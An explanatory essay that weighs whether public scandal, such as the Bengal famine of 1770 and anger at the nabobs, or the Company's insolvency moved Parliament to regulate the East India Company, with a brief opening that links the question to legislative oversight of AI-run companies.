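# Scandal and public outrage as triggers for reining in chartered companies: the East India Company and AI-run entities

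## What was the East India Company, and what hold did Parliament have over it?

The East India Company was an English trading corporation that began with a royal charter in 1600 and went on to rule much of India. For its first century and a half it traded mainly in goods such as spices and textiles. From the 1750s it also became a territorial power, with an army, tax revenues and millions of subjects. Between 1773 and 1858, the British Parliament gradually took control of it through a series of statutes. There was much to be angry about, including a famine in Bengal in 1770, the fortunes of the "nabobs" (a hostile name for Company men who came home rich), the conduct of Warren Hastings, the governor-general whom the House of Lords tried for seven years, and a rebellion in 1857. It is harder to tell how far anger drove the statutes, because money, party politics and the expiry dates on the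 Company's charter were often reasons to legislate too.

The answer is also relevant to AI-run entities, which are companies or similar legal bodies in which AI systems make the decisions with little or no human direction. These systems may be AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools over many steps. If legislators rein in powerful companies mainly after a public scandal, then their control over an AI-run entity depends largely on whether it would cause scandals that outsiders could see early enough to act.

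### A trading company with the powers of a government

A chartered company was created by a grant from the Crown or Parliament, which gave it privileges such as a trade monopoly and sometimes powers to govern and make war. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, examined the records of 16,740 meetings of the East India Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, and traced how the Company's powers grew. The founding charter let it license traders, make laws and punish offenders, so long as its laws were not "repugnant to the Laws of England". It gained the right to raise its own forces and to make peace with non-Christian rulers in 1661, acquired Bombay in 1669, and could mint money by 1677. European rulers commonly gave trading companies such powers at the time, because doing so brought them commerce and conquest without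 their having to pay for it directly.

Two bodies in London governed the Company. The shareholders, or proprietors, met every quarter and elected the directors each year; the directors met three times a week and ran the business. In India the Company had three main bases, Bengal, Madras and Bombay, each with its own president and council. A letter from London and its reply took about ten months, and Srivastava notes that the Company's men in India could start a war and make peace in that time. The directors therefore exercised control mainly by choosing whom to send, which is why they fought hardest over appointments when Parliament tried to take their powers.

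The Company became a territorial ruler in Bengal. In 1756 the nawab of Bengal (its ruler, nominally a governor under the Mughal emperor) attacked the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive, commanding the Company's troops, retook the town in January 1757 and beat the nawab at the Battle of Plassey that June. The Company won again at Buxar in 1764, and in 1765 the emperor granted it the diwani, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Srivastava puts the number of new taxpayers at 10 million, twice the population of England. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had twenty million subjects and an army of fifty thousand.

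The Company took all of Bengal's public income but left most of the governing to a deputy of the nawab, whom it paid to run the courts and the police, according to *Administrative Organization*, a chapter from an imperial-era history of India. London ordered the Company's men in Calcutta to "retain our primitive characters of merchants". Native officials had no effective superior, and the Company lacked the means to protect the people who were paying it. From 1767 it spent much of the surplus tax on Bengali goods for sale in Europe. Edmund Burke, the member of Parliament who later led the prosecution of Hastings, observed that in other countries trade produced the revenue, while in Bengal the revenue paid for the trade. The chapter describes British rule as a remarkable success and Clive as a great man, so hostility to British rule does not explain its criticisms.

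### Why Parliament could act, and why it waited

Parliament had a hold over the Company because it renewed the charter, made law for British subjects, and could lend money. Its routine leverage came from the charter. Ministers renewed the Company's privileges for short periods and could demand more money each time. When news of Clive's winnings reached London, the government began long negotiations that led to a law requiring the Company to pay the Crown £400,000 a year, about a quarter of the £1,650,000 that Clive expected it to clear annually from Bengal. In the early 1770s the Company ran out of cash and asked for a loan, and its bargaining position collapsed. *Administrative Organization* gives the loan as £1.4 million, while Srivastava gives the proposed sum as £1.5 million.

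Parliament's legal authority over the Company was less secure than this suggests, because many people regarded a charter as a kind of property. In 1762, when French negotiators asked for the return of some captured districts, the English side answered that the Crown had no right to interfere in the property of a corporation. The Company could also argue that it held Bengal from the Mughal emperor, so Parliament had nothing to take back. The drafters of the 1773 Act avoided the problem by basing it on Parliament's authority over every British subject, wherever he was, without addressing who owned Bengal.

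Srivastava thinks this quarrel over title both slowed things down and helped provoke the state into asserting itself. On her reading, the directors had once treated the Company's sovereignty as a privilege on loan from the Crown but came to treat it as the Company's own right, and the state was reacting to that claim as well as to misrule. She counted how often sovereignty came up in directors' meetings from 1750 to 1775 and found peaks around peace agreements with European rivals, around the diwani, and highest of all in 1773. She also notes that a 1698 petition used the phrase "rights, privileges, and inheritances", while in 1773 the directors spoke only of rights.

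Srivastava's argument is a useful corrective to accounts based only on scandal, but the evidence for motive is thin. Directors would be expected to talk most about their rights in the year Parliament threatened those rights, so the 1773 peak in such talk may be an effect of the Act. The minutes record what the Company claimed, but contain little evidence of why members of Parliament voted as they did. By Srivastava's own account, Lord North, the prime minister, chose not to press the question of who owned Bengal. In 1783 the directors were again defending their "rights and privileges".

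Parliament also had reasons to leave the Company alone. Counting customs duties, a payment on tea and the £400,000, the state was receiving a little under £2 million a year from it. Members of Parliament held Company stock, which paid 12½ per cent in 1767, and returning servants used their fortunes to buy parliamentary boroughs, the small constituencies whose seats were for sale. Distance also made oversight harder. Calcutta was five or six months away by sea, and the official despatches went to the directors, who had every reason to be discreet. The parliamentary inquiry that followed the diwani was largely about who had a claim to Bengal and its revenue, rather than how Bengalis were faring under the Company as their new tax collector.

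Control came in stages, and six statutes mark most of the way.

| Year | Statute | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Regulating Act (with a separate Loan Act) | Created a governor-general and council in Bengal with authority over Madras and Bombay, and a supreme court at Calcutta |
| 1784 | Pitt's India Act | Put the Company's government of India under six government commissioners, the Board of Control |
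| 1813 | Charter Act | Ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India, except in tea, and left it the trade with China |
| 1833 | Charter Act | Ended the Company's trading altogether and left it as an administrator |
| 1853 | Charter Act | Let the Company go on governing with no fixed term, and opened its civil service to competitive examination |
| 1858 | Government of India Act | Transferred the government of India from the Company to the Crown |

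According to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*, the 1784 Act also gave ministers the last word on the Company's nominations for its officials in India. In practice, supervisors had less power than the law suggested, because they depended on the people they supervised for information. Srivastava quotes the directors telling Hastings that they could not discover what many Indian offices were really worth, and so were leaving it to him to work out the cuts.

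From 1793 Parliament granted the Company's powers for twenty years at a time, so the Company came up for debate in 1813, 1833 and 1853 whether or not anyone was angry with it. Scandal may have shaped the content of the three Charter Acts passed in those years, but it cannot explain their timing.

### Harm, scandal and the moment for a law

To ask whether scandal caused the other statutes, we have to distinguish the scandal from the harm. The sociologist Ari Adut, in *On Scandal*, defines scandal as "the disruptive publicity of transgression", and gives the publicity as much weight as the transgression. People can know about a wrong for years without any scandal. Most French politicians of the twentieth century relied on illegal funds, and although this was no secret, hardly anyone raised the matter until the late 1980s. In the decade that followed, investigators placed at least nine hundred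 elected officials under examination. Adut also points to scandals that grow from allegations nobody ever proves. He concludes that there is no direct relationship between breaking rules and causing scandal. That is perhaps too strong, since most scandals need at least the appearance of a broken rule, but it does mean we can infer very little about the size of the outcry in London from the size of a harm in Bengal.

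Distance widens the gap. *Political Scandal* (Thompson, 2000) reports a common complaint that the press barely mentions famines and civil wars in distant places but puts the sexual antics of a junior minister on the front page. Thompson does not accept this as a reason to ignore scandal, which he thinks touches "real sources of power". But the complaint describes fairly well the position of a Bengali cultivator in 1770, who had no vote in Britain and no newspaper there to speak for him.

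Most of the terms political scientists use for what happens once the public is paying attention come from the American scholar John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three streams that run through government more or less independently. The problem stream contains the conditions people want officials to do something about. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists often work out long before anyone in power asks for them. The politics stream is made up of elections, party strength, lobbying and the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and willing politicians are all present, so a law can pass. If nobody has a proposal ready, the window closes and attention moves on. Somebody usually has to bring the streams together, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams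 and Policy Ambiguity*, describe these "policy entrepreneurs" as people who invest their own time, energy and resources in getting a change through. Burke is the obvious candidate in the Company's case.

A focusing event is a visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The term is Kingdon's, but the working definition is Thomas Birkland's, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets it out. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must do harm or reveal possible harm to an identifiable place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will hold attention. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, repeats the warning that such an event does not open a policy window by itself.

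News from eighteenth-century India fits the definition of a focusing event badly. It came by ship, months late, and the directors could have official word of a disaster before any minister did. Famines also fit badly because they build up over a season or more, through failed harvests and rising prices. DeLeo and his co-authors, writing about the Covid-19 pandemic, had to stretch the concept to cover disasters that build slowly. They suggest a continuum, on which bad figures that mount quickly enough can draw attention much as a sudden event does. On that view, a famine could in principle have worked as a focusing event, but only if the figures had reached London quickly.

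Six things have to happen for a scandal to bring about a law: harm, report, attribution, outrage, inquiry and law. Somebody suffers, and word of it reaches outsiders who could act. The delay before they hear is called the discovery lag, and for Bengal it was never shorter than the voyage. The outsiders then have to blame someone specific. This step is easy to overlook, and it matters most with famine, which can be attributed to bad weather. If they blame the Company, enough people have to care and say so where politicians will hear. Parliament then has to find out what happened, using powers to demand papers and witnesses, and a majority has to pass a law that changes what the Company may do.

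The chain can break at any point, and interested parties will try to break it. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that after disasters and industrial accidents, organised groups often work either to spread an issue or to contain it. The Company's directors were trying to contain one when they petitioned about their sacred rights. Parliament can also reach the last two steps, an inquiry and a statute, without any outrage, because a charter is expiring or the Company has asked for a loan. So to show that an outcry in the newspapers led to an Act a year or two later, one has to ask whether Parliament would have passed much the same Act, at about the same time, if the public had never heard of the harm.

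## Did the Bengal famine of 1770 turn Britain against the Company?

The famine of 1770 probably killed more than a million people in provinces whose taxes the Company collected, yet it did less to turn the British public against the Company than one would expect given its size. It began after the rains partly failed in Bengal and Bihar in 1768 and failed again in the late summer of 1769. By May 1770 people were starving across much of both provinces, and smallpox was spreading among them. Good rains came that summer, but they were too late for many.

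Drought caused the food shortage, and the argument over the Company's share of the blame is about tax and rice. In January 1770 John Cartier, who headed the Company's council in Calcutta, proposed forgiving about seven per cent of the land tax in the worst districts, but he dropped the idea ten days later because people were still paying. *Poetry as Resistance* (Islam, 2023) cites figures that W. W. Hunter, a colonial administrator, compiled from the Company's records a century later, which show that the Company remitted less than five per cent of the tax and added ten per cent for the following year. As a result, according to the University of Exeter's *Chhiattor-er Monnontor [The Bengal Famine of 1769-70]*, it collected more revenue in the famine year of 1770–71 than in the year of dearth before it. Islam puts the Company's contribution to a relief fund at 40,000 rupees.

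Some of the evidence of hoarding comes from the Company's own officers. On 24 April 1770 John Grose wrote from Rangpur, in the north, to warn Richard Becher, the Company's representative at the nawab's court, that a famine must follow if no rain fell within days, unless someone forced the "Monopolizers of Grain" to bring it to market. In July another officer, William Harwood, agreed to Becher's directions about sending grain to the city, but added that distress there could scarcely equal the misery in his own district. Islam concludes that senior officials ignored such warnings and let British merchants go on hoarding. The letters are good evidence that officials knew what was happening to the grain, but weaker evidence of who was hoarding it, since Grose did not say in that passage who the monopolisers were.

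Historians disagree about how far the Company's conduct caused the famine. Bandopadhyay (2023) argues in *The Bengal Famine of 1770 and State Formation in Two Spaces* that the British caused it. Most scholars, according to Bandopadhyay, think the Company neither directly caused the famine nor did much to relieve it. The economic historian Rajat Datta doubts explanations of Bengal's food crises that rest on colonial taxes and distorted markets, because India had both before British rule. His point does not excuse raising a tax during a famine, but it makes it harder to say that Bengal would have escaped famine under another ruler.

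Nobody knows how many people died. The traditional figure is a third of the population, or about ten million, which the Environment & Society Portal, a website on environmental history, gives as an upper figure. It goes back to officials at the time, such as Becher, who estimated in June 1770 that three people in every eight had died. Modern estimates are much lower. Datta, in a history of Bengal's economy, puts the toll at about 1.2 million, or four to five per cent of the population. The demographer Tim Dyson gives no estimate, but thinks ten million very unlikely and says that, on Datta's assessment, even five million may be too high. Outside Calcutta there were almost no population figures, the few local reports covered small and unrepresentative places, and many cultivators who disappeared from their villages had moved elsewhere. The lower estimates are better reasoned, though the range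 is still wide.

### How the news reached London

Hunter found only one serious warning to the directors from the months before the famine, a letter that Cartier sent in September 1769. At the usual speed it would have reached London early in 1770. The public learned of the famine about a year later, on 23 March 1771, when the Middlesex Journal printed an extract from a letter written in Bengal on 16 September 1770 and carried by the mail ship Lapwing. By then the worst of the famine was over, so public anger came too late to help its victims.

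Private letters carried much of the news because few people in Bengal could or would publish it there. The Company controlled printing, and the British scholars and artists in Calcutta depended on the Company for salaries or patronage. Islam finds that they were almost entirely silent about the famine, even those who lived through it.

The papers also kept reprinting the same few letters. On 4 September 1770 an officer in Calcutta wrote that more than 300,000 people had died in the Company's districts. He added that many charities were open, and that balls and concerts went on while people lay dying under the windows. Edinburgh's Weekly Magazine printed his letter in April 1771. CDSS, a country-dance society, lists four more printings between 23 May and 29 June in its index of old newspapers, presumably because the letter mentions balls. Two were in the Connecticut Courant and the Providence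 Gazette. Someone who read the story in several papers could easily have mistaken one man's letter for several reports.

The most damaging letter was an anonymous one from a Company servant in Calcutta. Morrisette (2010), in *No Occasion for Coffins*, a study of the famine in the British press, found it in many newspapers and in the Annual Register, a yearly review of politics and literature. The writer described dogs and vultures feeding on bodies in the streets, but he began with his colleagues' trade in rice. He wrote that they had seen from the dry season that rice would become expensive and had bought all they could. In many places they paid a rupee for 120 or 140 seers (a seer is about two pounds) and later sold it at 15 seers for a rupee, eight or nine times what they had paid. British readers who had blamed the drought could now also blame Company servants, though the writer named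 none of them.

### From the price of stock to the right to rule

The table gives the main items from the first year and a half.

| Date | Publication | What it printed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 1771 | Middlesex Journal | A letter from Bengal: at least two million dead within a few months |
| 26 March 1771 | Public Register | Letters that put the dead at anything from 1.5 million to 3 million |
| 30 March 1771 | London Evening Post | "Nothing materially bad" except a scarcity that affects the natives, and a loss to the Company of taxpayers and makers of goods |
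| 11 April 1771 | Weekly Magazine (Edinburgh) | The Calcutta officer's letter: 300,000 dead |
| 2 May 1771 | Berrow's Worcester Journal | A letter from Hooghly on drought, dearth and smallpox |
| 27 August 1771 | Middlesex Journal | A report that the famine was "artificial" and that those who caused it will face a British court |
| 23 November 1771 | Bingley's Journal | A "Mr. B" is home with over £100,000 from a rice monopoly, the chief cause of nearly 100,000 deaths |
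| 24 January 1772 | Public Advertiser | "Publicus" attacks Sir George Colebrooke, a Company director |
| 19 March 1772 | Public Advertiser | "Nemesis" mocks the Company's proposed new laws for Bengal |
| 12 August 1772 | Public Advertiser | A letter: Bengal has "perfectly recovered" |

Morrisette finds that the main worry at first was the famine's effect on the value of East India stock, which many readers owned. Accusations of monopoly followed later in 1771, and in 1772 writers began to ask whether such a company should govern at all. Publicus did not mind a man getting rich, but he thought it dishonoured the British government to let men like Colebrooke control three provinces, with the power to inflict famine on fourteen million people. Nemesis thought it would be useless to forbid the Company's deputies to profit from monopolies, and compared it to forbidding tigers to kill cattle.

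The broad order is plausible, but the stages overlap. The Annual Register letter, which alleged hoarding, was already circulating in the newspapers in 1771. Morrisette also places the report of an "artificial" famine towards the end of that year, although it is dated 27 August. In August 1772 a correspondent was still telling readers that there was nothing left to worry about.

The study also rests on very little evidence, thirteen printed items spread over four years. Morrisette wrote it as a graduate student, for a course on eighteenth-century Europe. He says that the press wrote relatively little about the famine and that few critics had humanitarian concerns. Thirteen items are enough to show that somebody in London had made a given accusation by a given date, but not how many people believed it or how often the papers took the Company's side.

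The issue of Berrow's Worcester Journal for 2 May 1771 gives some idea of how the story looked outside London. It printed a letter from Hooghly, a Dutch trading post, to a merchant, reporting that heat had dried the wells and burnt the crops, and that the European settlements had no food to give the people who came to them. The letter contained nothing against the Company. The same issue reported that the Commons had just rejected, by one vote, a bill to help the Company recruit soldiers, but the printer did not connect the vote with the famine. He gave far more room to supporters of the radical politician John Wilkes and to the lord mayor of London, then a prisoner in the Tower.

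### Pity for Bengal, or fear for Britain?

David Arnold's 1999 essay *Hunger in the Garden of Plenty* is the main modern study of the famine's effect on European opinion. Arnold thinks British readers were chiefly concerned with themselves. In his account, the reports made Bengal seem ruled by nature and its people more foreign, and some writers even blamed the starving for not rioting as the European poor would have done. Arnold accepts that the suffering "did not go unheeded", since it fuelled criticism of the Company's taxes and monopolies, but he traces that criticism to a fear that empire would corrupt morals, institutions and liberties at home. Bandopadhyay takes a similar view, and adds that attributing the disaster to Bengal's climate and character let the British refine their rule there without questioning it.

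Morrisette replies that Arnold assumes too much when he almost entirely leaves out humanitarian feeling. Morrisette relies partly on the historian Lynn Hunt, who argues that empathy across borders was growing in the eighteenth century. He also draws on Thomas Haskell, who argues that people feel bound to help strangers only when they see themselves as causally involved in the suffering and see a familiar way to stop it. Neither historian was writing about Bengal, and a general growth of empathy does not show what readers felt about this famine. Haskell's argument still helps explain why the hoarding charge mattered so much, since the charge tied the suffering to what Britons had done.

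The rest of Morrisette's evidence comes from newspapers, and it is hard to tell which of the two men it supports. When the writer in Bingley's Journal asked who would want riches "at such a price", he was asking about the rich man's conscience. Publicus ended with the dishonour to Britain. In 1774 the London Evening Post printed a speech attributed to the Bishop of St Asaph, who argued that the British in India had "destroyed, starved, and driven away" more people than lived in all the American colonies. As Morrisette says, this measures Bengalis and colonists on the same scale, but the bishop was opposing a bill about Massachusetts and used Bengal as a warning. In 1775 a correspondent of the Morning Chronicle called one rice dealer a "savage, unfeeling monster", but his letter was about the danger the Company posed to British government. Most of Morrisette's best witnesses showed some pity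 for Bengalis and then drew a conclusion about Britain.

The literature of the time supports Arnold a little more clearly. Samuel Foote's comedy *The Nabob*, first performed in 1772, does not mention a famine. John Clarke wrote a satirical poem in response to the famine, accusing the Company's men of leaving Indians to "starve by millions", but Islam finds that the victims hardly appear in it. The only English poem he knows of that gives them much space is John Scott's "Serim; or, the Artificial Famine", published in 1782.

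On balance, Arnold seems right about what most critics cared about, and Morrisette seems right that a minority cared about more than that. Their disagreement matters less for the question of control, because frightened critics can press for a statute as hard as compassionate ones. Islam quotes Arnold as holding that the reports "prompted a greater degree of parliamentary scrutiny" through the Regulating Act of 1773, so even Arnold, who doubts British compassion, thinks the famine had some effect on the law. But critics who fear for Britain may be content with a statute that protects it and does little for Bengal.

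### What the famine contributed

The famine gave the Company's enemies an accusation that was easy to repeat. Two of them published major attacks in 1772. William Bolts, a merchant whom the Company had deported from Bengal, published *Considerations on India Affairs*. He had left in 1768, so his case against the Company's monopolies did not depend on the famine, but his readers had been hearing stories about rice for a year. Alexander Dow, an officer in the Company's army, added a volume to his *History of Hindostan* with an essay on Bengal's decline under the Company and a plan to restore it. Dow's history also described how the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb had helped his people in times of scarcity, and Scott later quoted that passage beside his own description of British merchants guarding piles of grain. American opponents of the Tea Act repeated the charge, and one wrote in a 1773 pamphlet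 that 1.5 million had died "not because the Earth denied its Fruits" but because the Company and its servants had cornered the necessities of life.

The accusation did not lead to anyone being held responsible. When the directors asked about the monopolies, the council in Bengal denied the charge and blamed Indian officers, landholders and tax collectors. Muhammad Reza Khan, the deputy who had been running the nawab's government, faced charges but was acquitted. No Company official involved in the rice trade ever stood trial, although the Middlesex Journal had predicted otherwise. Afterwards the Company said as little as possible, which Arnold calls "bureaucratic amnesia", and by the middle of the nineteenth century officials had largely forgotten the famine.

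The famine may also have turned Britain against the Company by damaging its finances. The London Evening Post pointed out in March 1771 that dead Bengalis would pay no taxes and weave no cloth. A doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, argues in *Colonial India and the Bengal Famine* that the Company nearly bankrupted itself within a few years of taking over a province, which forced the government to step in. Borah, in *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70*, goes further and claims that the famine led to the international credit crisis of 1772. The tax records don't fit a sudden loss, because the Company extracted more from the survivors in 1770–71 than it had collected the year before. A slower loss is more plausible, as fields were abandoned and many of the spinners and weavers who made the goods the Company sold in Europe died. If so, the famine may have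 done more to prompt Parliament to intervene by weakening the Company's finances than through newspaper coverage.

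## Was it anger at the nabobs or the Company's insolvency that moved Parliament in 1773?

The Company's insolvency explains the timing, since Parliament would probably not have passed the Regulating Act in 1773 without it. Anger at the nabobs came first. It helped start an inquiry and seems to have influenced part of the Act, but it was not strong enough to make the Commons punish Robert Clive, the most famous nabob. The two causes were connected, because the money Company men sent home helped empty the Company's treasury in London.

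### The men who came home rich

By the early 1770s the nabob was a stock villain in British pamphlets, plays and parliamentary speeches. In 1771 Town and Country Magazine, quoted by Joshua Ehrlich in History Today, defined a nabob as someone who had "by art, fraud, cruelty, and imposition obtained the fortune of an Asiatic prince" in the Company's service and had come home to show it off. The magazine also portrayed him as a bad scholar, because educated people expected travellers to bring back learning as well as money. The word is a corruption of the Persian *nawab*, and Britons used it for both Indian rulers and Company servants, as Lawson and Phillips (1984) note in *Our Execrable Banditti*.

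Critics attacked the nabobs for the plunder and bribes they had taken in India, but most often for what they did in Britain. Nabobs bought country estates and paid more than the going rate for seats in Parliament, which critics said made politics more expensive for everyone else. The diarist Horace Walpole complained in 1761 that "West Indians, conquerors, nabobs, and admirals" were attacking every borough in the general election. He later called England "a sink of Indian wealth". The Earl of Chatham, who as William Pitt the Elder had led Britain through the war with France, feared that the nabobs had brought home "Asiatic luxury" and Asiatic principles of government.

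The nabobs also offended people's sense of rank. Lawson and Phillips repeat a story about a nabob named Smith, who became high sheriff of Berkshire in 1779. He apparently called a county meeting to arrange a road through the attendees' land, so that he could reach his house without passing through the "little stinking town of Hungerford". The story may be exaggerated, but it gives a fair idea of what the neighbours minded.

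Samuel Foote put all this on stage in his comedy *The Nabob*, which opened on 29 June 1772. Its villain, Sir Matthew Mite, has just returned from India with a fortune. The mayor of a borough called Bribe 'em visits him to negotiate a price for its seats in Parliament. In the main plot, according to a synopsis on a University of Toronto site, young Sophy Oldham offers to marry Mite to save her family from the debt they owe him.

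Foote was following the public mood rather than creating it. Two London reports from the month before the opening survive in the CDSS index. The first, dated 6 May, claimed that several gentlemen's clubs had resolved to admit no nabobs, after the "dirty transactions" coming to light before a Commons committee. The second, dated 12 May, claimed that ladies had resolved not to dance with nabobs in public. Its writer presented the anger as sympathy for oppressed people, and thought that the general detestation did "great honour to the humanity of the nation". Both items are "we hear" gossip, so they are better evidence of what readers enjoyed believing than of what any club did.

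The nabobs' wealth was easier to resent than deaths in Bengal. News of the famine had come in a few letters, months late, but people in Britain could see a nabob's house and carriage every day and had a man to blame for them. Unlike the famine's victims, the people he injured also had a voice in British politics. A squire who lost a borough to a richer bidder could complain to his friends in the Commons. The report of 6 May went on to denounce a masquerade at which two thousand people had spent about 10,000 guineas on tickets and costumes in one night while Britain's poor were dying for want of bread.

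The number of nabobs who won seats gave little basis for the fear that they would buy up Parliament. Lawson and Phillips say that only a handful of new members with Indian fortunes entered the Commons in the elections of 1761 and 1768, and that they did not form a coherent lobby. The historian H. V. Bowen, in his chapter on the policy-makers, finds that nineteen of the 558 members of the 1768 Parliament had been to India, seven of them Company directors. The number of nabob members rose to about 45 between 1784 and 1790, according to *The East India Company, Britain and India 1770–1790* (2013), a chapter in a history of the Company and religion. Even then they never acted together, and they had limited influence on Indian legislation. Most returning servants seem to have been content to live as minor country gentlemen.

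Counting members leaves out some kinds of influence. UK Parliament's *The East India Company and public opinion* describes a fear of the nabobs, their agents and the people who took their bribes. Adut points out that a scandal can have an effect even if nobody proves the allegations. Similarly, Walpole's complaint was wrong about the 1761 election, but Lawson and Phillips do not think historians should dismiss it, because Britons knew little about India and many already suspected that an eastern empire would upset society at home.

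### Clive before the Commons

This anger reached Parliament in the spring of 1772, when General John Burgoyne, the member for Preston, moved for a select committee and became its chairman. The House of Commons asked the committee to look into the "nature, state, and condition" of the Company and British affairs in the East Indies. The remit was broad, and the members were soon hearing about the conquest of Bengal fifteen years earlier.

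The hearings then made the scandal bigger. Evidence given to this committee supposedly persuaded the clubs to shut their doors, and Foote's play opened while the subject was still fresh. So the inquiry produced much of the outrage as well as responding to it. Ahmad (2005), in *The British Enlightenment and Ideas of Empire in India 1756-1773*, lists the books and pamphlets on the Company from these years and finds that they came in bursts, in 1767, 1769 and 1772–73, each around a particular crisis. The Company's opponents and its own officials had both learned to print speeches, letters and reports for the public, so the volume of print partly reflects what politicians were doing as well as how angry the public was.

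After Plassey, Clive took a fortune in presents from the nawab his victory had put in power, and he later drew a pension of about £30,000 a year from Bengal's land revenue. He did not deny taking the money, but argued that such presents were customary, that he had served the Company well and that he could have taken far more. In the best-known report of his evidence, he recalls walking through the nawab's treasury with gold and jewels piled on either side of him, and says he is astonished at his own moderation. He also published the speech he had made in the Commons when members first proposed an inquiry.

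The case came to a vote in May 1773. Burgoyne put forward three motions accusing Company officials of abusing their power, and Clive defended himself in the House on three successive days. (Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act* dates the motions to 1772, the year the committee began work.) The Commons was willing to condemn such abuse in general terms and accepted that Clive had received about £234,000, but it refused to declare that he had abused his powers. It finished by passing a motion from Alexander Wedderburn, an ally of Clive, that credited Clive with great services to his country, and he was not punished.

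Clive's escape from censure is hard to reconcile with the idea that public outrage drove the Commons. He was the obvious target, since he was rich and famous and had admitted the main facts. But members may have thought it unfair to ruin a war hero for doing what everyone in his position did, and still have wanted rules to stop others from doing the same. Anger could not carry a censure through the House, but it may still have influenced the Regulating Act, which was before Parliament at the same time.

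### How the Company ran out of cash

The financial trouble began in Calcutta. In October 1769 the council there decided it needed an emergency fund, because the Bengal revenues were disappointing and its civil and military costs kept rising. It raised cash through bills of exchange. A Company servant paid rupees into the Calcutta treasury and received a bill that the Company had to redeem later in London, in pounds. This got his savings home and gave the council money to spend at once, but it left the directors with the debt. The directors had set limits on these bills in 1768 and 1769, but their servants far exceeded them. By July 1771 vast numbers of bills were arriving in London. They broke the directors' terms, so the Company had grounds to refuse them, but on 31 July two of its committees advised paying because they feared a refusal would badly damage its credit. According to Bowen's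 chapter *The East India Company crisis of 1772*, the Company's liability for Bengal bills rose from £296,562 in 1770–71 to £1,577,959 in 1771–72, nearly as much as the annual surplus Clive had once expected from Bengal. Then a credit crisis spread across Europe in 1772. In the second half of the year the Company defaulted on its customs payments and failed to repay large loans from the Bank of England.

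Bills of exchange connect anger at the nabobs with the Company's insolvency. They were one of the main ways Company men sent their fortunes to Britain, so the same transfer that made a man rich enough to buy a borough could leave the Company short of cash. The nabobs were, in effect, among the creditors the directors chose to pay.

The Company also had trouble selling its tea. History Home's *The Regulating Act for India, 1773* blames the Company's failure to pay the state on the loss of American sales since 1768, when smuggled Dutch tea had about 85 per cent of the market. By 1773 the Company had 15 million pounds of unsold tea. Bowen puts much more weight on the bills and the disappointing returns from Bengal, which seems right, because within a year the bills alone added well over a million pounds to the Company's debts. Tea mattered more to the rescue, as Parliament also passed the Tea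 Act in 1773 to help the Company sell its stock in America.

The dates show how anger and insolvency ran alongside each other.

| Date | The nabobs | The Company's money |
|---|---|---|
| 1769 | | The share price peaks; in October the Bengal council sets up its emergency fund |
| 1771 | Town and Country Magazine defines a nabob | In July the directors' committees advise paying the Bengal bills |
| Spring 1772 | Burgoyne's Select Committee hears evidence | |
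| June 1772 | Foote's play opens | |
| Second half of 1772 | | The Company defaults and asks the government for help |
| Winter 1772–73 | | A second committee, the Committee of Secrecy, examines the Company |
| May 1773 | The Commons declines to censure Clive | |
| Summer 1773 | | Parliament passes the loan and the Regulating Act |

### Which cause did more?

Sources disagree about what moved Parliament. Banglapedia's *Regulating Act, 1773* says that plunder by Company servants and the famine awakened Lord North's ministry, while Schlager Group's *British Regulating Act* gives equal weight to financial crisis and public scandal. Robins (2012), in *The Corporation That Changed the World*, argues that the Company's malpractice, oppression and stock-market excesses shocked contemporaries into regulating it. Bowen says ministers were already uneasy about the conduct of Company servants early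 in 1772, but concludes that financial considerations "above all else" prompted the government to intervene. The state stood to lose money in several ways if the Company could not pay.

Bowen adds that the same was true of the 1767 inquiry, the best comparison available. Chatham was then prime minister, and the Company had recently acquired the diwani. According to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (2019), he thought the Company should keep its trading privileges while its charter lasted but had no right to the revenue from its territory. He also knew that London merchants would pay the treasury well to end the Company's monopoly. The government failed to establish its claim to the revenue and settled for an annual payment and a limit on the Company's dividend.

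In those years the Company itself wanted reform. Its directors were trying to change how their servants ran the administration, courts and trade of Bengal, and they often needed Parliament to legislate in support. Ministers, as Bowen describes them, neither wanted nor sought new responsibilities in India. So when the revenue looked safe, the government took a share of it and left the governing to the Company. It took an interest in how the Company governed only once the revenue was in danger. The insolvency was new, but dislike of nabobs was present on both occasions, as Walpole had been complaining about them since 1761.

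The comparison is imperfect because the anger was stronger by 1772. Britons had read about the famine and rice monopolies, and Bolts and Dow had published their attacks. Ahmad finds that the argument had also changed. After military defeats and insubordination led the directors to decide in 1769 to send supervisors to India, writers debated how Britain ought to govern Bengal. Several published detailed plans, so North had proposals to choose from when the Company became insolvent. In Kingdon's terms, the insolvency opened the policy window, and years of criticism had helped fill the policy stream.

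The source of North's bill is another clue. Maccoby's *India America 1773—4* traces its proposals to the Committee of Secrecy, which the Commons appointed to look into the state of the Company. North's government did not base the bill on the work of Burgoyne's committee, which had already spent a year on Clive and his colleagues. The *Further report from the Committee of Secrecy*, which has 181 pages, with tables, was on sale in London in 1773, but it must have had less popular appeal than Foote's play.

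The Act's preamble, reprinted in Fordham University's *An Act For Establishing Certain Regulations For The Better Management*, justifies the Act on the ground that the Company's charters had failed to prevent "various abuses" in its government at home and in India, "to the manifest injury of the public credit" and of the Company's commercial interests. It does not list the people of Bengal among the injured.

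A preamble is a public justification, and ministers may have had motives that they left out. Ahmad, following the historian Quentin Skinner, argues that politicians have to defend what they do by principles their audience accepts, and that even insincere ones then have to act more or less consistently with what they have said. On that view the preamble is at least good evidence of what North expected Parliament to accept. He could have appealed to the public's disgust with the nabobs, which was at its height, but he led with credit. Some contemporaries also linked India to the nation's credit. *The Present State of the British Interest*, a pamphlet of 1773, described the Indian territories as the main support of national wealth and credit. It also counted the private fortunes of Company servants as a gain to the nation, reckoning that they had brought Britain about £700,000 a year since 1757.

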